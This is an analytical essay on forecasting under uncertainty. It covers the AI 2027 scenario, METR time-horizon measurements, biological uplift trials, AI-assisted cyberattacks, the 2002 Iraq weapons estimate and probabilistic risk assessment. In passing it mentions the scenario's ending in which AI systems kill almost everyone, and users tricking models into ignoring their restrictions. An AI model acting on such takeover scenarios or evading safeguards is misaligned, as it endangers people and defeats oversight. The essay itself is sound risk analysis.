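Working through several scenarios instead of one can lead people to assign them probabilities that add up to too much. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which specialists judged the possible futures of Canada and Japan. The futures excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the specialists had split the futures into more specific scenarios and judged those, the totals came to well over one. Open-minded specialists usually made better forecasts than the others, but they showed the strongest effect because they could find something plausible in every story.

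Tversky and Derek Koehler had offered an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. On this theory, people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, and a description has more support if it makes them think of more evidence. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A,B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. If A consists of the separate cases A₁ and A₂, then

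s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the cases makes people think of evidence that they would otherwise have missed. Students in one of their experiments estimated that 58% of American deaths were from natural causes. Others, who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%, so the separate causes together made up 126% of all deaths. The true figure for natural causes was 92%. Splitting the category therefore improved the first estimate and made the second worse.

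People tend to underestimate causes that a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named groups of causes, such as the battery and the ignition, and a branch for all other problems, to which people assigned about 8% of failures. Others saw a version without three of the named groups. They should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems" to include the missing causes, but they assigned 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

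Someone who lists three ways AI could cause a disaster and finds each unlikely may overlook most of the risk by leaving out other routes. This omission is part of the multiple-stage fallacy. It helps to describe the rival outcomes in equal detail and to make all the probabilities, including one for "something else", add up to 100%. It also helps to ask someone who hasn't seen the list to name more routes before settling on that last number.

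### What the authors of AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known recent scenario about AI. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do most coding, then most AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, companies and governments race ahead and AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, companies and governments slow down and people survive.

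The authors call the story their best guess at what the future might look like, but also "one of many possible futures". In November 2025 they added a note to correct a misunderstanding, saying that at publication they had thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

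The most likely year for an event can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029 and the forecaster gives a 75% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

The full *AI 2027* story is less likely to be right than its date alone, because it also includes particular events in Washington, Beijing and the company. An outside reader's *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) lists 53 predictions from the story. If each independently had a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of all 53 coming true would be 0.9⁵³, or about 0.4%. The real figure could be much higher, since fast progress would make many of them come true together.

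### The argument over the timeline model

The story drew on a model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One version of the model extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main objections was to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

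If the first doubling takes five months, n doublings take

50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

so even an infinite number would take only 50 months. Ten doublings take 33 months and 20 take 44. An AI system that starts with a time horizon about 1,000 times shorter (ten more doublings) therefore arrives only 11 months later. With a constant doubling time of five months, it would arrive 50 months later. Titotal complained that the choice of curve largely determined the answer, whatever the present abilities of AI, and that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly.

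Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario, then released a new model in December 2025. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon would mean AI can take over coding, and people strongly disagree about how much the trend should speed up. Lifland and his colleagues now rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also use AI companies' revenue.

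The old model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He still makes a smaller allowance for mistakes in the new model.

### How the forecasts have fared

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the original forecasts, had expected slower progress than the authors did. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that three of the other forecasters moved towards its position during 2025, and that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved back early in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather dismiss its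 human programmers than stop using for coding. In November the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported a further update towards shorter timelines. He thought the direction was right, but gave less than a 50% chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027, which was lower than the authors' estimate.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario against events. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable trends at about 65% of the predicted pace. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this to 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are combined. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

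The authors thought their section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the story, China's government has by then brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a high priority, but the authors saw no sign of this. They also doubted that the leading companies were as secure as in the story. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured this poorly.

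Ramez Naam, a critic of such forecasts, thinks that even the technical trends look better than they should. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could do at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than in the scenario. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most people, superforecasters above all, had expected too little progress. Both findings can be true, because the scenario could be too fast and still be closer to the truth than most of the alternatives.

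Taken as a conjunction, the story has already failed, because what it predicted for China did not happen on time. Its forecasts of technical progress have done well. Aschenbrenner's predictions had a similar record, with the technical ones mostly on track and the political ones behind. This gives readers some reason to trust the story on the speed of AI progress, but less reason to trust its later chapters on what governments do and what the AI systems want.

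### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting limits on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

Writing a scenario is also a good way to find gaps in an argument. AI 2027 was written one period at a time, which meant deciding what each group knew and could do before describing its next move. Someone who writes only "AI will improve and governments will take control" can avoid asking which officials know about the improvement, or what happens if another country steals the model first. The first full draft of AI 2027 was discarded and the process repeated. The scenario also has a second ending, written to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

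Precise predictions are also easier to correct later, because they expose problems that a vague prediction such as "security will improve" would not. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's security as good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In the scenario's August 2026 self-assessment, it was unclear how to count AI agents in that classification, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against them.

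A reader can test a scenario by marking each event the story depends on and asking what the people in it would do if that event didn't happen. If they would reach the same outcome another way, the outcome is more probable than the story. If nobody can think of another way, the event needs much more evidence than a paragraph of narrative.

### Layering and the 2002 estimate on Iraq

People can also lose track of uncertainty without telling a story. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical weapons and was making more. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production.

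The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) used the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new evidence. The committee considered this legitimate and often useful, but faulted assessments that did not carry forward the uncertainty of the earlier judgements.

The judgement on chemical weapons rested largely on some trucks. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, which a presidential commission published in 2005, sets out the reasoning:

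1. Satellite images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at suspected weapons sites.
2. Iraq had used such trucks in chemical weapons shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so their presence indicated chemical weapons.
3. There were so many shipments that Iraq must already have distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To do that, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

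Every step after the first was doubtful. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the trucks also served as water trucks for fire safety, which ordinary ammunition depots need too. The number of shipments was misleading because the United States began photographing more sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see more activity. For some of these sites, they had no earlier pictures for comparison. The WMD Commission concluded that the extra photographs might explain part of the increase.

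The fourth step was weak even if the trucks did carry chemical weapons. United Nations inspectors could not account for about 550 old artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and in 1998 they had reported that the agent was still usable. Iraq could have been moving old shells. Seven intelligence reports described new production, but the analysts didn't consider these reports highly reliable and told the committee that they hadn't based their judgement on them.

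The wording became firmer as the claims moved further from the evidence. The trucks were a "possible indicator" of chemical or biological weapons activity, and Iraq "may have been" moving chemical weapons. But in the 2002 estimate the agencies wrote that Iraq "has begun renewed production" and raised their figure for its stockpile from 100 tons or less to between 100 and 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year". In 2000 they had written "we believe that Iraq has chemical agent", but in the 2002 summary they wrote that "Baghdad has" chemical weapons. A box on confidence levels listed the claim under "high". Analysts from several agencies later said that "we judge that" would have reflected their views better.

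After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites with the help of inspections and interviews. They concluded that the activity there had been conventional maintenance and logistics.

The CIA's defence deserves some weight. *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, complaining that the committee had spent a year dissecting a document that the agencies had to write in less than a month. McLaughlin later admitted that the summary lacked qualifications but, according to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), said that anyone who read the whole estimate would find plenty to debate. He is probably right, but many readers of such documents read only the summary.

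### Doubts that disappear between reports

The same thing can happen when one writer cites another. The 2002 estimate also included a claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same document and called the claim "highly dubious". Kerr explains that some later reports, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration that December, left out the dissent. Someone who read only those reports would not have known that the agencies disagreed.

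Repetition can also make one source look like several. The WMD Commission criticised the President's daily briefing because frequent items on one subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. His reports also reassured analysts who were unsure whether Iraq had chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the analysts' confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" their confidence about biological ones.

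AI 2027 has lost some of its qualifications in a similar way. On the day it was published, co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, ran *Introducing AI 2027* with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported on the later revisions, it said the authors had predicted something that would "likely occur by 2027". This turned the most likely year into a date by which the event would probably have happened, although the article went on to explain that 2027 was never a certainty. A writer who cites only the "likely occur by 2027" claim could then report that the authors had abandoned a confident prediction.

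Forecasters can also double-count evidence within their own work. In the August update, Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and all three feed into the same larger model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if three people had worked separately with different models and agreed.

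### Recording confidence at each step

The WMD Commission recommended that analysts state how uncertain each judgement is, how much it depends on a few narrow indicators, and what else could explain the evidence. A table makes this fairly easy. The one below applies the recommendation to the trucks, using invented probabilities.

| Claim | Main evidence | Other explanation | Chance if the earlier claims are true | Chance that all claims so far are true |
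|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tanker trucks were at the sites | Satellite images | Mistaken identification | 99% | 99% |
| They were there for chemical weapons | Iraq's use of such trucks before 1992 | Fire safety | 50% | 50% |
| Iraq had distributed chemical weapons to its forces | Number of shipments | More photographs | 60% | 30% |
| Iraq had restarted production in the past year | Need to fill the weapons | Old shells | 70% | 21% |

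Each of the last three claims has at least a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true, but the chance that all four are true is only 21%.

The 21% leaves out other ways Iraq could have restarted production. If there is still a 10% chance that it had done so when the chain fails, the total is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.10, or about 29%. If someone then shows that such trucks are common at ordinary depots, and the probability of the second claim falls from 50% to 10%, the chance of the full chain drops to about 4% and the total to about 14%. An analyst who had recorded only "Iraq has restarted production, high confidence" would not know that the news about the trucks mattered.

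A note on the quality of the evidence should accompany the numbers. One good photograph should change a 50% estimate from someone who has no idea much more than a 50% estimate based on long records of how often such trucks carry chemical weapons. The note should also identify the original source of each piece of evidence, so readers can see when two rows depend on the same informant. Anyone who cites the final judgement should include its probability, date and weakest step.

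## From AI capability to a security threat

The first three links of the sample argument lead from better models to criminals who can break into more systems, and then to greater damage. Each link needs its own kind of evidence, but writers often defend all three with a graph that is relevant only to the first.

| Link | Evidence it needs | What writers usually offer | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
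| Capability grows | Repeated measurements on work like the work an attacker must do, and a reason to expect the trend to last | A graph of test scores | Progress that stalls, or that stays within tasks a computer can mark |
| Capability gives people real ability | Trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools | A model's score, or an expert's impression of it | A large, realistic trial in which the model makes little difference |
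| Ability causes harm | Records of who attacked, how, and what they would have done without AI | One alarming incident, or a worst case | Attackers who lack a motive, materials or organisation, or defenders who improve faster |

### What a time horizon measures

The most quoted measure of capability growth is probably METR's time horizon. METR has skilled professionals do many of its tasks, which are mostly in software and research, to find out how long each one takes. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

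P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

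In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors corrected some common misreadings. The time horizon is not how long an AI system can work unattended, since AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Nor does it mean that a model can take over every task shorter than its horizon. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under seven hours, and a 99% chance on tasks of about 16 minutes. Nobody can check the 99% figure yet, because measuring that level of reliability would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length.

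Reliability matters more for some threats than for others. A criminal who automates attacks on thousands of companies can tolerate a 2% success rate if failures have little consequence, but a group with one chance to carry out a plan needs nearly every step to work the first time. A writer should therefore say what success rate the feared attack requires before citing a time horizon.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The doubling time is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in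 either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task would, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if more skilled people did the harder tasks.

### How far the trend can be extended

If the time horizon is 27 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours in a year. At the long-run rate METR originally measured, one doubling every six to seven months, it would be a little under 100 hours. After two years, the higher forecast is nearly eight times the lower one.

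Even one year is hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the earlier trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Her March correction relied partly on the estimate for a single model, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

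Over longer periods, it becomes unclear what the number would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. In its January note, METR says that none of its tasks can show whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular advice.

A trend also lasts only as long as its causes do. One possible cause is AI itself, if models speed up the research that produces better models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation of this effect at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,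 who think higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The company's rate of progress changed by far less, so such self-reports are a poor substitute for measured results.

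### From test tasks to other work

Progress on software tasks may not carry over to the work an attacker has to do. In a January note, METR put time horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatic trial and error, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models came closer.

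Real software work is also harder than the test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. METR's testers were often new to the material, and an expert who knew it might have finished up to 10 times faster. That explains only part of the gap, which Naam puts at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

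Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the graph tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. This seems too strong for cyberattacks, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, just as METR's software can check whether a task was completed. But Witkin also points out that few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, while in a defended network one clumsy attempt can alert the owners. The trend on software tasks is therefore fair evidence that models will find more security flaws, weaker evidence that they will get through a defended network, and very weak evidence about laboratory work.

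### Whether models help people do more

A model adds to a threat only if people can do more with it than with the tools they already had. This is its uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model and existing tools) − P(success with existing tools alone)

Writers sometimes give a ratio instead of a difference, which can sound more alarming. If the share of people who could carry out an attack rises from 1% to 4%, that is a fourfold increase but an uplift of only three percentage points. The ratio helps estimate how many more attacks there might be, and the difference shows how many more people per hundred could carry one out.

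Trials on biological tasks in 2025 and 2026 gave very different results depending on what people had to do.

In May 2025 Anthropic described a small planning trial in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Novices with access to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts' scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

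In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that represented the practical skills needed to produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

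At about the same time, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. That result alone doesn't show that novices with AI would do very well in the laboratory, because the test doesn't measure whether a novice can notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand.

Active Site's result limits how large the uplift could have been, but it doesn't show that there was none. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from minus nine percentage points to plus six. The trial is therefore good evidence against a 10-point rise from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a three-point rise. It is also weak evidence about later models, or about people with some laboratory training, who might be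 better at telling good advice from bad.

The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., February 2026) still listed as an open question how much AI will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

### Motive, materials, organisation and defence

People who can carry out an attack may never do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that is common in national security:

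risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets an attack succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. If a more capable model affects only what attackers can do, it changes only part of the threat term. But the Federation notes that AI may affect all three terms at once. If each rises by half, the risk, which is their product, is about 3.4 times as high.

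Evidence of motive comes from past attempts, court cases and intelligence about groups. These records can be misleading when an attack becomes easier. The fact that very few people tried an attack when it was nearly impossible doesn't show how many would try if it were only difficult.

A biological attack also requires materials. Harvard's Belfer Center calls the screening of synthetic DNA orders a major gap, because existing US rules improved screening for federally funded research but did not bind all private suppliers. That assessment may be out of date, since Zvi's *AI #196* listed a new national screening policy in November 2026. A writer whose argument depends on this gap should check what the policy requires and whether suppliers comply.

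States and armed groups also need an organisation that can use a new capability. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors 10 times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the science has advanced by a century and submarines are much easier to find. A navy would still have to build the sensors, place them and train people to act on what they detect. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", meaning how well an armed force can absorb AI.

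Finally, defenders have AI too. Suppose that 10,000 people a year want to attack a hospital and 5% have the skill. Of those with the skill, 20% organise an attack, 30% of the attacks get past the defenders, and 10% of the break-ins do serious damage. That makes three serious cases a year. If AI raises the share with the skill to 20%, the number rises to 12. If hospitals then use AI to repair their software and only 10% of attacks get through, the number falls to four.

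The last figure assumes that every hospital makes the repairs. If only half do and attackers choose targets at random, there are eight serious cases. If attackers can tell which hospitals are still vulnerable and attack only those, there are 12, the same as if no hospital had made any repairs. Evidence about the best-defended organisations, or even the average one, can therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

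### What experts expected for biology

There are no recorded AI-enabled epidemics, so researchers have asked people for estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median estimates.

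| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards have two parts. AI companies prevent users from tricking models into ignoring their restrictions, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together they remove about 90% of the increase in risk. In a related question, the first part also required the most capable models to be proprietary, since a company can't enforce restrictions on a model that anyone can download and alter.

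The second and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile. A world where half of all non-experts could make influenza is much closer to disaster than one where a model has passed a written test, yet the experts' median risk estimate is slightly lower for the first. They may have taken the test result as a sign of many other abilities, or the estimates may be too rough for such a small difference to mean anything. In either case, a reader shouldn't treat the 1.5% as a measurement of what passing the test would cause.

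The test result arrived much earlier than most participants had predicted. They had expected it after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had already met the condition in April 2025. This matters for the baseline too. A single forecaster with these numbers must satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

where p is the chance that the model passes the test in time and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. When the model passes, such a forecaster should raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

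Doing so automatically could be a mistake. Someone who expected the result in the 2030s probably imagined that AI would be able to do much else by then, so a 2025 model's pass might show that the test was easier than it looked. The Active Site trial gives some support to this interpretation, but we would have to ask the experts again to learn how far they have changed their minds.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead converts a trial result into a risk, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of similar events. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of operational planning also found significant effects. Another version, *Dual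 Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so a change in the assumed size of an epidemic would matter as much as a change in the uplift. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and reached similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

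It will take a long time to learn from experience whether any of these numbers is wrong. The chance of 10 years without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%, so 10 such years would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

### What the cyberattacks of 2026 show

Cyberattacks are common enough to leave records. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

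This is much better evidence of a present threat than a benchmark, but it only partly supports the sample argument. Link 2 predicts that untrained criminals will break into systems that only expert teams can break into today. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, most of the targets were probably not that hard to attack. The rise fits better with criminals using familiar methods more often because each attempt costs less. That would also support link 3's conclusion that damage will rise, but it calls for different remedies, since basic security would help a great deal.

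Organisations are still at risk even if good practice stops "nearly all" attacks. If it stops 98%, then 20 of every 1,000 attacks succeed. If AI makes attacks so cheap that attackers launch 10,000, then 200 succeed. Many organisations also don't follow good practice, and attackers can look for them.

Measuring how much of the rise AI caused requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Some criminals would have attacked anyway with older tools. Investigators may also have found more signs of AI because they started looking for them. One method is to compare attacks in which AI should help a lot with attacks in which it should help little. Suppose the first kind rises from 100 to 300 a month and the second from 100 to 180. If both would have grown by the same amount without AI, then AI accounts for about 120 of the 200 additional attacks of the first kind. The comparison fails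 if criminals have switched from the second kind to the first, or if AI has increased both.

Other useful evidence would be logs from seized computers that show which steps the model carried out, or a sudden fall in a group's attacks after a company cut off the group's access to the model. Such a fall would be especially persuasive if groups using other models kept attacking at the same rate.

### The PHP flaws

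On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

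SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. The break-ins show that the flaws were usable and that somebody was trying to use them, but they can't show what share of real websites was at risk, because the researcher had made the decoys easy to attack.

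Neither the lack of mass attacks nor how close the danger came is very strong evidence of how serious the threat was. Attackers may have found the flaws hard to exploit on ordinary sites, or the repairs and restrictions may have come in time. If they did come in time, the lack of attacks shows that the defence worked but is little evidence of what would have happened without it. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, and five days is a short period. To distinguish these explanations, one could compare sites that installed the repairs at once with similar sites that waited, and check both for signs of entry some months later.

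The episode does support the rebuttal that defenders can use the same tools first, since people using AI found two serious flaws and reported them for repair. But it is one case, and it is well known because the flaws became public. If a criminal group used AI to find a flaw and kept it secret, nobody could yet count that case as evidence against the rebuttal.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have long dealt with chains of this kind. In probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, they list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the barriers that should stop it. At a nuclear power station, a sequence might begin with a broken pipe and end with damage to the reactor core if the cooling and its backup both fail. For each sequence, the assessor multiplies the yearly frequency of the first event by the chance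 that each barrier fails, given the earlier failures. Adding up the sequences gives the expected number of accidents a year:

F = Σ fᵢ × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails | barrier 1 has failed) × …

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start with the system's features, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it has access to. They trace causal paths from these features to harms in society, record the evidence and assumptions for each path, and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. A workbook combines the results into a report card. For the sample argument, the assumptions would include that criminals can get the model and that hospitals haven't made the repairs, so a reader could see which estimates to change if either proved false.

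Because there is little past data, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities, which makes the uncertainty easier to see. If three successive steps each have a chance of between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A single figure from the middle of that range would look much more informative than it is.

The method works less well for AI than for reactors. Engineers can test pumps and valves separately and combine their failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network into parts that can be tested this way. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody has listed, and its behaviour can change when a developer retrains it. Human attackers cause a similar problem because they look for the weakest barrier.

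### When one step is missing

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, one step with a probability of zero rules out a path to harm, but other paths may still be open. Suppose novices can't turn a flaw into a working attack, but they could buy a finished one from an expert, and the chance that this leads to serious harm within a year is 1%. If a skilled group could also use the model to work faster, with an independent 2% chance of serious harm in that year, the total risk is still about 3%.

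An estimate of zero uplift may also be wrong. If none of 30 novices in a trial succeeds, their true success rate could still be almost 10%. A company that reports "no uplift" from such a trial has shown only that any uplift is unlikely to be very large. Time horizons are also doubling every few months, so a test of this spring's model is weak evidence about what people will be able to do next spring, although progress on software tasks won't necessarily help them in a laboratory.

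A missing step provides real safety when every path to the harm requires it, attackers will struggle to supply it, and somebody would notice if they did. For biological attacks, obtaining materials probably comes closest to meeting these conditions, which may be part of why the experts expected so much from safeguards that included screening. But screening covers only the orders that suppliers check, and the Belfer Center warns that someone could split a suspicious order among several suppliers. It's hard to name any such step for cyberattacks, since the attacker needs little more than a computer, a model and an unpatched target.

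## From a security threat to government action

Link 4 of the sample argument is that rising damage will lead to a law requiring licences. Writers often compress it into a sentence such as "the danger will be obvious, so the state will step in". This is a prediction about politics, so even good evidence about what AI models can do doesn't support it.

The unstated premises are mostly about particular people. Somebody in authority has to notice the danger and blame it on AI rather than on hospitals that neglected their software. That person needs a suitable legal power and the staff and money to use it. Companies, other officials or voters may resist. The government also has to choose the measure that the argument predicts rather than pay for repairs, issue guidance or take a company to court.

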